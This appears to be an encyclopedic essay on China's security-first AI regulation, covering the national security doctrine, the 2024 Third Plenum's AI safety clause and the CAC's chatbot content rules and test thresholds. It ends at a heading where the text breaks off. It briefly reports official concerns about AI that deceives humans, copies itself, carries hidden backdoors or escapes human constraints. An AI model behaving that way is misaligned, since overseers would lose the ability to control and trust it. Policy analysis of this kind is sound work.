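# Security-first AI regulation in China: national security doctrine, the Cyberspace Administration and the 2024 Third Plenum

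## National security doctrine and the case for putting security first

Security-first AI regulation is the view that artificial intelligence should develop only within limits set by the need to prevent threats to the state, Communist Party rule and public safety. Some Chinese officials, agencies and scholars hold this view, though the label "security-first" comes from observers. The official formula is equal emphasis on development and security, which the Chinese government recommended to all countries in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a statement of principles for governing AI. The main rival view in China, known as "inclusive and prudent supervision", is that regulators should give new technology room to grow and step in when risks become clear. Both views draw on the same national security doctrine.

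### Who sets direction and who writes the rules

The Communist Party decides the direction of Chinese policy, and state agencies turn it into rules. The Party's Central Committee, Politburo and specialised commissions issue decisions and meeting summaries in very general language, sometimes with only a clause on a given technology, as in the Central Committee's July 2024 reform Decision. Ministries and regulators then draft the regulations and standards for companies, and the general language leaves them a good deal of discretion.

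The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, does most of that drafting for AI and led the work on the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes technical standards and also wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Ministry of State Security oversees intelligence and the secret police and reports to the Party's top political-legal body, according to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). Its public contribution on AI consists largely of warnings. The Central National Security Commission, headed by Xi Jinping, sits above all of these bodies. According to Trivium China's *Feeling AInsecure* (2023), it coordinates security policy between Party and state institutions and advises the Politburo.

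Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", which causes trouble for anyone who reads these bodies in translation. In English, "AI safety" suggests accidents and malfunctions, while "AI security" suggests hackers, spies or subversion. Official translators have to choose each time. The English version of the government's 2025 white paper on national security translates *anquan* as "safety" for food and drugs, "security" for politics, and "safety and security" for AI. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. His questions just before and after were about thinking machines and ethics, which suggests he meant safety. Yet *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026), a People's Daily article on the people's line of defence in cybersecurity, opens by quoting the passage. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may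 be worried about a chatbot's bad medical advice, a stolen database or a rumour about the leadership, and often does not say which.

### The Overall National Security Concept

Xi proposed the Overall National Security Concept on 15 April 2014, at the commission's first full meeting. Translators also call it the "holistic approach" or the "Overall National Security Outlook". The Party wrote it into its basic strategy in 2017, and in 2020 added the coordination of development and security to the guiding principles of the next five-year plan. The government's fullest public account of the concept is its May 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*.

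The doctrine sets out its elements in order, with the security of the people as its purpose, political security as its foundation and the national interest as its criterion. Economic security comes next as a base, with military, technological, cultural and public security as safeguards. Political security means the security of Communist Party rule and the socialist system. The government calls it the "lifeline" of national security and puts it first among national security tasks.

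The white paper holds that the purpose and the foundation cannot conflict, because the Party, the people and the country are "an inseparable whole". Without political security, the government argues, China would fragment and the people's long-term interests would be lost. This position is coherent, but it rules out by definition the hard case, where a measure protects the Party at some cost to citizens. For AI, it also means that what a chatbot tells users about politics is a top-priority concern, no less important than fraud or faulty medical advice.

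The doctrine is also distinctive for its breadth. The white paper names twenty fields, including the military, food, the deep sea and the polar regions, and lists AI and data last. The government says the scope changes as the country develops.

The white paper is fairly balanced on AI. It describes frontier technologies as double-edged and emerging fields as a new frontier for national security, where technical progress has outpaced governance. It says that China has built a system for supervising and assessing AI safety/security, on the principle of giving development and security equal weight, and that it is speeding up legislation. The white paper also calls for new technology to advance in an "active yet prudent manner", which is close to the language of the rival camp. Elsewhere, it describes AI as a field in which China must achieve its own breakthroughs.

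### The argument for regulating early

The most authoritative text that the security-first side can cite is part of one sentence from the Central National Security Commission. On 30 May 2023 the commission called for safeguarding political security and improving "the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence", according to the official readout, Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023). The commission also told officials to prepare for worst-case and extreme-case scenarios, and adopted a document on building a risk monitoring and early warning system. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* interpreted the statement as a sign of tension between the wish to lead in AI and the fear of its social and political effects, and noted that it followed a warning from American scientists and executives about AI's peril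 to humankind. The readout does not mention that peril. It groups AI with data, places both alongside political security, and does not specify how they should be governed.

That November, the Ministry of State Security published an article on how to resolve the national security challenges of AI, which the law firm Akin summarised in *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The ministry listed data theft, cyberattack, and risks to economic and military security as threats. It proposed better laws, global governance and a more modern security apparatus. These points do not amount to a case for regulating before harm appears, since a government could accept them all and still prefer to wait.

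The minister, Chen Yixin, makes the case for acting early in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, an April 2024 essay for the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. He argues that risks now change quickly, mix with one another and grow as they spread, so that a problem in one field becomes a problem in another. Security work should therefore shift towards early warning, rapid response and "proactive shaping". Chen lists AI among non-traditional risks, together with biology and data, and calls political security the highest form of national security. On this reasoning, officials should set limits on AI before release, because a technical or commercial problem can become a political one faster than they can react. The essay carries more weight than a professor's column because Chen wrote it as a serving minister, but it is still one minister's account of the doctrine and does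 not bind companies.

Chen applied the argument to AI at length on 13 September 2026, in the CAC's own magazine. The article lists six risks, and the finance site 金融界, in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), carried them in Chinese:

- Hostile forces can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours at low cost, which threatens political, institutional and ideological security.
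- AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of malicious code. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- Foreign intelligence agencies gather data with AI tools, while careless Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign AI products. Open-source agent tools, which act on a user's device, add the danger that outsiders take over the controls.
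- Countries with a lead in AI use export restrictions, industry standards and closed ecosystems to hold others back.
- Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions unsettle social order, and the law lags behind.
- AI is changing warfare, with the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as Chen's example.

Political security comes first on the list, as the doctrine requires. Chen sees the matter as urgent because AI is so widely used. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, and daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that his remedies include an AI security supervision platform, tougher security reviews and faster legislation covering research, development and use.

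Chen has a real case on cyberattack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a genuine jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Martin points out that Chen does not allege that anyone had used either model against China. The warning about political rumours matters most to the doctrine, but the article describes what hostile forces can do without showing how far such material has changed anyone's mind. Supporters of the security-first view would reply that waiting for such proof is a mistake.

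The Party press also takes up this theme, with varying authority. A People's Daily theory article of June 2026, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), calls AI a key variable for national security that is redrawing its boundaries, and cites Xi on identifying and preventing potential risks. Sun Ruiting, an associate professor of Marxism at Beijing Union University, offers a more individual view in Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper for intellectuals. In *筑牢国家网络安全屏障*, Sun (2026) wants developers to build security into systems at the design stage, so that they have "immunity" beforehand instead of being fixed after something goes wrong. Sun also wants stronger enforcement by regulators. Neither article is a statement of law, and Sun's opens with the familiar official pairing that there is no national security without cybersecurity and no modernisation without information technology, which acknowledges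 the importance of development as well as security.

### The danger of falling behind

Supporters of inclusive and prudent supervision can draw on the same white paper, which states that not developing is the greatest insecurity of all. The official English version softens the Chinese superlative to "stagnation leads to insecurity". The government reasons that when growth, reform and opening up stall, the country becomes no safer and also weakens the economy and technology on which its security depends.

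The argument for putting security first in AI is partly about power. *A Reshaped World?*, an analysis of ChatGPT and national security by Huaqiao University scholars, argues that leadership in AI research and applications will do much to decide the global distribution of power, through productivity, the ability to set standards and the control of information. A country that comes second in AI would then lose ground in information, the field that worries the security ministry. The argument is also about dependence. The Chinese version of the white paper concedes that others still control some of the key core technologies China needs, a sentence missing from the English version.

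The security services themselves also need good AI. Zhu, in *AI Empowerment of National Security*, treats technology as a key support for modernising the national security system, and cites the 2024 Third Plenum's call for "technological empowerment" in that field. On this reasoning, a rule that slows Chinese laboratories also slows Chinese cyber defence. Chen's list unintentionally gives this argument some support. If Chinese users leak secrets by typing them into foreign chatbots, better Chinese chatbots are part of the solution, and rules that hold back domestic products could lead to more leaks.

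The case for prudence, here meaning patience, also rests on the difficulty of predicting harm. Regulators cannot tell in advance which uses of a new technology will cause harm, so early rules are likely to address the wrong problems and burden firms that have done nothing wrong. Later rules can address problems that have been observed. China has some experience with the permissive approach. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the years from the 2017 national AI plan to early 2020 as a "Go-Go Era" of ambitious goals, heavy investment and minimal regulation, when leaders saw AI as a way to close the technological gap with the United States. But that was before chatbots had hundreds of millions of users, so the period is a weak guide to how the same patience would work today.

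This view extends beyond economists and companies. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that at a Politburo study session in April 2025 Xi stressed self-reliance, application-oriented development and a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" for AI. That November, the CAC's chief engineer, Wu Dong, told a conference that China would keep AI development a priority in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). So the disagreement does not divide neatly between the internet regulator and the economic planners.

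Chen himself does not fall neatly on one side of the divide. The September 2026 article, translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), opens by calling innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement. Chen also wants more basic research on chips and software. An earlier *Qiushi* article by Chen, from April 2026, lists six categories of threat to China, the last of which is the technology contest between great powers, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). The first five match the struggles Chen set out in 2024, when technology was only a part of the struggle against foreign hegemony. The head of the security ministry thus increasingly treats falling behind in technology as a threat in its own right.

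The two camps disagree about which mistake China could not undo. The security-first side fears political damage from a rumour or breach that spreads across fields before anyone can contain it, while the other side fears losing ground in technology, because rivals who get ahead can set the standards and cut off supplies. The doctrine does not settle the question. The white paper calls development the "primary task" and national security the "top priority", and it follows the line about stagnation with another saying that development is impossible without security. The legislation does not settle it either. Since January 2026 the Cybersecurity Law has had an article on AI that promises, in a single sentence, support for research and computing power, stronger risk monitoring and wider application. In a newspaper article translated in *2026: Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence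 Through Rule of Law in Cybersecurity* (Cowhig, 2026), the law scholar Zou Xuegeng takes this to mean that the law treats AI neither as a mere source of risk nor as a field exempt from regulation. That is a fair reading, and it leaves whoever writes the detailed rules to decide which goal comes first.

### Can a doctrine this broad exclude anything?

Critics object that an open-ended concept covering twenty fields can turn any question into a security question. Lau (2025) and colleagues at the consultancy China Policy, commenting on the white paper, observed that security concerns now permeate daily life and blur the line between protecting the state and watching society. Critics can point to Chen's essay, which calls on officials to consider every risk that might affect national security and counts more than twenty laws devoted to the subject since 2014, plus over 110 laws and regulations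 with security provisions. The ministry's warnings about AI have also broadened. In July 2025 they concerned malicious users who might turn AI into a "hidden weapon", in the words of Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). By June 2026 they extended to the intermediaries that give customers access to several models at once, as MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) reported.

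The government anticipated this objection in its white paper, which states that comprehensive security "pursues neither over-securitization nor absolute security" and that China opposes overstretching the concept. It adds that data security reviews cover only activities that affect or may affect national security, not ordinary cross-border business. This approach can reasonably be defended, since a government can watch many fields without restricting them, and most governments now treat food supply, energy and computer networks as security matters.

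But the reply is weaker than it looks. The white paper's complaint about over-securitisation concerns tariffs, export controls and technology restrictions that other states justify by national security, as does Chen's fourth risk. The document gives China's own officials no test for deciding when a matter falls outside national security, and "may affect" is a low threshold. The duty to stop non-political risks from turning into political ones lowers it further, because almost any public grievance could become a political risk. The critics are therefore right about the text, but the text alone does not show how often officials use the latitude it gives them.

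An official who wants to block a burdensome AI rule can invoke national security as readily as the official who drafted it. The economy, science and technology are also on the list of twenty fields, and the government describes the country's right to development as one of its national security red lines.

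## What the July 2024 Third Plenum asked for and what followed

Under the national security doctrine, officials largely decide for themselves how to balance security against development. The closest thing they have to an order from the Party leadership on AI safety is a clause of a few words in the Decision, the reform document the Central Committee adopted in July 2024. Observers disagree about which dangers the clause covers.

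### What authority the Decision carries

A plenum is a full meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, whose roughly 200 voting members include the country's most senior officials. The committee holds several in each five-year term and usually devotes the third to economic and social reform. The Third Plenum of 1978 began "reform and opening up".

Xi headed the group that drafted the 2024 Decision. He said in an explanation to the plenum that the group had worked for more than seven months and made 221 changes in response to 1,911 suggestions. The Decision has sixty items, on subjects from land reform to the army, and a deadline of 2029.

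The Decision binds Party members, and through them the ministries and legislature they run, but it is not a law, and no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. The Party group in charge of the legislature's standing committee met the day after the plenum to begin turning the Decision into legislation, according to *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* by NPC Observer, a site that follows China's National People's Congress. The Central Committee had named seven laws to pass or amend, including a finance law and an environmental code, but none concerns AI. For most items without a named law, NPC Observer expected the legislature either to pass general provisions and let other bodies fill in the details, or to leave the matter entirely to those bodies.

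### Where AI appears in the text

The Chinese text of the Decision mentions AI in four places. Two are about growth and cooperation. One lists AI among the strategic industries that the state should promote, and the other lists it among the fields for joint projects under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. Supporters of inclusive and prudent supervision can cite the strategic industries passage as readily as their opponents can cite the safety clause.

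In the official English version of the safety clause, the Party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The literal version is firmer, since "oversight" can mean little more than watching. Neither version specifies a regulator, a type of AI system or a danger.

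The AI clause appears in the Decision's national security section, under an item on public security governance. The same item covers emergency command, disaster prevention and relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological hazards. Cybersecurity comes immediately before AI, in the same sentence.

The clause on generative AI is eleven items earlier, in the part on culture. There the Central Committee asks officials to improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI, as part of governing the internet. The sentence before it is about managing news propaganda and online opinion together, and the item ends with the protection of minors online. The Central Committee uses "improve" for generative AI, which the CAC's Interim Measures had already regulated for almost a year, but "establish" for the safety system.

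The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, blurred this distinction when it described the safety system as a step in line with the goal of managing generative AI better. The layout of the Decision does not support that link. Xi also treated the safety system separately. In his explanation to the plenum, he named it among measures to coordinate development and security and left out generative AI. His mention of the clause shows that it mattered to the leadership, but it was not a prominent one, since the communiqué that closed the plenum does not mention AI.

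### Which dangers the safety clause covers

Because the clause comes after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, similar to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. Sheehan is confident that it did not mean the content that chatbots produce, which has its own clause. In an interview the following month (Colville 2024, *How China Thinks About AI Safety*), Sheehan said that Party documents had long used AI *anquan* to mean ideological and political security, but that some were now using it in a sense closer to the Western one, which includes concern about catastrophe.

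The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) went further, calling the plenum Xi's clearest signal yet that he takes seriously the "doomers", who think AI could threaten humanity's existence if nobody restrains it. It based this partly on the clause and partly on the views of scientists the Party listens to. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, said in July that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. Xi had written to Yao in June, and The Economist presented the letter as praise for his work on AI. But Sheehan told Colville that the letter congratulated Yao on twenty years of working in China, which makes it weak evidence of Xi's views on extinction.

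The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi put forward in October 2023, is better evidence that the idea had reached China's top leaders. It includes the principle that AI should always remain under human control. Sheehan traces that wording to a 2021 ethics document from an expert committee of the science ministry. But a principle in a diplomatic statement does not prove that the same worry motivated the plenum's domestic clause nine months later.

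The clause can also be read as routine security language, with AI joining a list that grows whenever a new technology becomes important. In a review of the year in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI wrote that the plenum had classed AI safety as a matter of both national security and public safety, which fits any of the three readings. An August 2024 Xinhua interview with the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, about how China would carry out the Decision in this field gives the routine reading some support. According to the summary in *AI Safety in China #17*, Zhuang spoke of strengthening home-grown models and computing power, guiding the use of AI across industries, and holding safety/security "bottom lines" through standards. An official preparing for a catastrophe would probably not have begun with domestic models and computing power.

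### The study guide and the line on "uninhibited growth"

The most quoted evidence for the catastrophic reading comes from a study guide for Party cadres. In the translation The Economist used, the guide says China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". The English quotation alone does not show whether it refers to AI or to economic growth in general.

The Chinese text shows that the line is about AI. The line comes from *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, compiled by Study Press and the Party Building Books Publishing Press, in the answer to question 97, on why China must establish a regulatory system for AI safety.

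The translation "uninhibited" is less reliable. The Chinese phrase, *cufang zengzhang*, is an economic term for growth that comes from adding more labour, capital and materials instead of using them well. The think tank CSIS, which published a bilingual version, translates it as "extensive growth". Its usual opposite in Party language is "high-quality development", which the same paragraph sets as the goal, with AI as an important engine. The paragraph rejects "development first, governance later", a phrase that echoes the familiar Chinese criticism of polluting first and cleaning up afterwards, and calls for developing and governing at the same time. "Uninhibited" makes this sound like a call to hold AI back, but the original is closer to a warning against careless expansion.

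The Economist also combined two separate points from the guide when it reported the guide as saying that AI must always be controllable because it will determine "the fate of all mankind". The Chinese text says that AI has a bearing on the fate of mankind, in a sentence introducing a paragraph on why China should take part in global AI governance and lead it. The demand for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI appears in other paragraphs. Senior leaders had used that phrase for years, and Sheehan found that the context usually pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI more than to the technical safety of the systems.

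The dangers the guide names are modest. It says AI may change the structure of employment, strain the law and social ethics, infringe privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, with effects on government, economic security and social stability. The answer does not describe loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts outside human direction and that people cannot stop. Sheehan reported almost the same list from an official explainer, which is probably this text. The answer does warn of AI risks that are hard to foresee and asks for "forward-looking prevention", so The Economist was right that the writers wanted regulators to act early. The guide also describes AI security as part of the Overall National Security Concept, but its list of sixteen national security fields, under question 95, leaves AI out. The government's white paper included AI ten months later.

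The guide is good evidence of how cadres were supposed to understand the clause, because its two publishers belong to the Party's propaganda and organisation departments. It is weaker evidence of what Xi thinks about AI, although The Economist passed on a report that he had edited it personally.

A follow-up article in the People's Daily supports the opposite reading. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable, which Sheehan considered close to Western discussions of AI safety. The newspaper belongs to the Central Committee, but an opinion article in it does not settle what a Central Committee decision means.

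On this evidence, Sheehan's narrower claim is the most convincing. The clause concerns public safety, and since generative AI has a separate clause, this one is hard to read as a demand for more censorship. The Economist's claim goes beyond the documents, since neither the Decision nor the guide mentions machines escaping control. The routine reading explains the guide's list of risks well, but it doesn't easily explain why the Central Committee wanted a new system instead of asking officials to improve existing ones. The drafters may have left the danger vague on purpose, since rival ministries can more easily accept a vague clause.

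Some scholars value the clause for what it could do for the economy, even though it is the one that looks most like an order to put security first. Zhang and Li (2025), writing from an institute of industrial economics, argue in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* that the new system would remove institutional constraints and release new sources of growth. They want the state to lead supervision, with roles for markets and communities.

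### What officials have built since

The first result was the Framework, a non-binding document that TC260 published in September 2024. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association at the AI summit in Paris, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Sheehan had suggested watching for a Chinese equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The association is the closest equivalent so far, but it is a group of existing institutions and has no regulatory powers.

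The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists, notes that this was only its second on the subject, after one in 2018, and that Xinhua's report is the fullest public account. According to that report, besides the remarks on self-reliance, Xi called for faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines. He also asked for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. These are the tools of disaster management, which fits Sheehan's reading of the plenum clause. Remarks at a study session guide officials but create no duties for companies, and Xi did not put any one agency in charge.

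In October 2025, the Central Committee repeated Xi's list of laws, policies, rules and guidelines in its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. Most of the recommendations on AI concern spreading its use through industry, science and public services. The passage on national security adds AI to a group of emerging fields, including data, biology and space, in which the state should build up its capacity. Such recommendations guide the drafting of the plan, which the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, leads. The plan directs the work of ministries and local governments but does not regulate developers directly.

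Only one of these measures has the force of a statute: the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026. Its promise of "safety supervision" uses the same Chinese term for supervision as the Decision, which makes it the clearest trace of the plenum clause in national law. But the article covers only what the state will do. It gives companies no new duty, carries no penalty of its own, and leaves the details to other agencies and the CAC, which coordinates work under the law. NPC Observer had expected much the same of the legislature.

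The planning agency made the most recent promise on 3 November 2026, when it announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). The announcement has no legal force. The agency can propose and coordinate, but the legislature passes laws and bodies such as TC260 write the standards. In 2024, The Economist had counted the economic planners among those who wanted faster development. They may have since changed their minds about the risks, or they may want a say in rules that are coming anyway.

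### The national AI law

A comprehensive AI law would be the most obvious way to carry out the plenum clause, but China has been slow to produce one. According to The Economist, the government planned a law for 2024, then quietly dropped it from that year's agenda because its agencies disagreed. The industry ministry drew attention to safety, while the science ministry and the planners favoured speed. Most security officials, in this account, saw falling behind the United States as the bigger danger. If that is right, the security services were far from united behind security-first regulation, even though their minister wrote about acting early.

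The legislature was in no hurry to pass an AI law either. Four days before the plenum opened, the official responsible for drafting the law warned against giving priority to either safety or expediency. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a speech from around the same time in which a senior legislative official favoured using existing rules flexibly and running local trials. By then, scholars had proposed two drafts of their own. Both contain provisions relevant to the most advanced systems, including special requirements for AI above a certain size and exemptions for open-source models.

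There is a respectable argument for delaying an AI law, because a statute is harder to rewrite than a departmental regulation. Sheehan told Colville that Chinese regulators issued their rules on deepfakes and similar content five days before the release of ChatGPT and had to start again within months. The drawback of waiting is that separate departments write the rules, each for its own immediate problem, and a danger that falls outside all their remits can go unaddressed. In September 2024 Sheehan expected the text of a law to take at least two more years, and in November 2026 the planning agency was still promising to speed up the work.

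Singer and Sheehan (2025) offer a broader explanation for the delay in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. They argue that Chinese AI policy cycles between control and growth, depending on how leaders see the country's technological position and economy. On this view, the plenum clause set a long-term task when leaders were anxious about catching up, so officials could support safety in principle and put off anything that might slow Chinese firms. The theory fits the events of 2024 well, but it is less useful for predicting when the law will arrive, because outsiders cannot observe how confident the leadership is.

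### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

For a long time, open discussion of losing control of AI came mostly from scientists, but it has moved closer to the centre of the Party since the plenum. The official accounts of the main sessions at the World Internet Conference in November 2025 barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* concluded that experts, not yet top leaders, were driving discussion of extreme risks at the conference.

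A year later such talk appeared in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

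The essay shows that the Party's editors now consider the subject fit for cadres to read about, and that an official can raise it without seeming eccentric. This is a real change from the 2024 study guide, which went no further than jobs, privacy and social stability. It does not show that Xi or the Politburo shares the essay's view of how near the danger is. *Qiushi* publishes leaders' speeches, but also articles by ministers and scholars that don't commit anyone else to their views. The essay is also about global governance, and warning about human survival in that context helps present China as a responsible power without requiring anything of Chinese laboratories. A binding rule that developers test their models for loss of control before release would be a stronger sign, but the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law contains no such requirement.

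## How the Cyberspace Administration controls AI content

China has binding rules on AI content, and a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) about what the chatbot says. The CAC regulated online content for years before it turned to AI, and its AI rules still reflect that work.

### Why an internet regulator took the lead

After the national AI plan of 2017, the science ministry led on AI and the CAC had only a marginal role. The CAC's role grew because of the Party's concern about news feeds. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces the first binding rules to a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose apps used algorithms to decide what each user read. Personalised feeds could displace the officially approved top stories, so the Party saw them as a threat to its power to set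 the public agenda.

The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They required platforms to adjust their lists of hot topics by hand to reflect government priorities. Platforms also had to "actively transmit positive energy", a demand that Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce. Other provisions, which had little to do with politics, protected delivery workers whose schedules an algorithm sets and gave users the right to switch recommendations off.

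The rules also created the algorithm registry, which the CAC has reused ever since. Developers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must tell the regulator how they trained an algorithm and on what data, and submit a security self-assessment.

Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023, prompted by fear of deepfakes. They required labels on generated content, real names from users and an entry in the same registry. The CAC therefore had a working procedure and some experience of dealing with AI firms by the time Chinese companies began building rivals to ChatGPT, but it had less technical expertise. Sheehan reports that officials at early meetings about the registry showed so little technical understanding that company staff resorted to explaining things with metaphors.

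### What the Interim Measures forbid

The main rules on chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven Chinese central government agencies issued together. The rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover laboratories that only do research or companies that use a model internally. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

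Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Party's official list of civic virtues. They may not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. The same article of the Measures also covers discrimination, intellectual property and privacy. The academics Zou and Zhang identify the safety and security of content as the Measures' particular concern.

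A provider is also legally responsible for what its chatbot writes, as its producer. A provider that finds illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Penalties come mostly from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

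Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which include almost any popular chatbot, need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. On this basis, the CAC also runs a filing system for whole generative AI services. Apps that only call a model already on file go through a lighter process and register with the CAC's local offices. Both the services and the apps must show users the model's name and number.

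### From training data to release

The detailed tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in force since November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, and *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes Chinese AI standards as non-binding guidance. But the introduction to GB/T 45654-2025 lists filing and registration among the standard's purposes, so a company that ignores it will have to convince the regulator some other way. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft the standard.

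The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of socialist core values, including subversion, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice.

A company that wants to train a chatbot on text from a web forum must first take a sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must leave out the whole forum. Otherwise it may use the forum but must still filter the contents. Staff then check at least 4,000 items of the training text by hand, and no more than 4% may fail. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, with a limit of 2%.

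Once the model is trained, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and tests the model on a sample of 1,000. At least 900 answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and samples 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample (285 questions) and no more than 5% of the second (15 questions). The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

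One reason a government so concerned with political security accepts a pass mark of 90% is that the test applies to the model's raw output, before the service's own filters. Providers must also screen what users type, and the standard describes a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly. Singer and Sheehan suggest that the government also tolerates some failures because a chatbot's slip about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions.

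The standard has the same thresholds as its forerunner, TC260-003, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The forerunner was stricter in other ways. It barred companies from training on information that the authorities had blocked, and from building on another firm's foundation model unless that model was on file. Providers were also to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help to make biological weapons. The 2025 requirements omit these clauses and add checks for hidden backdoors and rules for models that run on phones.

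### The dispute over the 2023 draft

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023 that was much harsher than the final version, and took comments until 10 May. DigiChina translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the draft a "makeshift effort" to assert control over chatbot content as companies rushed into the market.

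Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu, which had just released an early chatbot, lobbied quietly. Their best argument was that companies could not technically comply with the draft. It required output to be "true and accurate", but no developer knew how to stop a language model from producing false statements, and no company could vouch for the truth of training text from millions of websites. Read literally, the draft would have made every chatbot illegal. The final text came out in July.

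| | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mentions research and development | Exempts research and non-public use |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth and objectivity | Providers take measures to improve both |
| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
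| Bad output | Retraining within three months | Retraining with no deadline, and a report to regulators |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where other laws are silent | None of its own |

Article 3 of the July text also provides for "inclusive and prudent" supervision graded by type of service, and for equal emphasis on development and security. The economic planning agency signed second, after the CAC. Zhang Linghan, a law scholar active in the debate, titled an analysis of the new rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" (Singer and Sheehan's translation).

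The critics got almost all the changes they wanted, except to the political clauses. The July text kept Core Socialist Values and the provider's responsibility for content. It also added bans on content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image, neither of which the draft had named. In return, the drafters dropped a vague ban on anything that might upset the economic or social order. The compromise put security first for political speech and took a more patient approach to accuracy, research and most commercial questions.

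The episode is also evidence that such rules don't come down from Xi. Sheehan argues in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers have done more to shape them than top leaders have. They still worked within limits, and objecting publicly to the political clauses would have been far riskier than objecting to an impossible accuracy standard.

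### Does control tighten when China feels strong?

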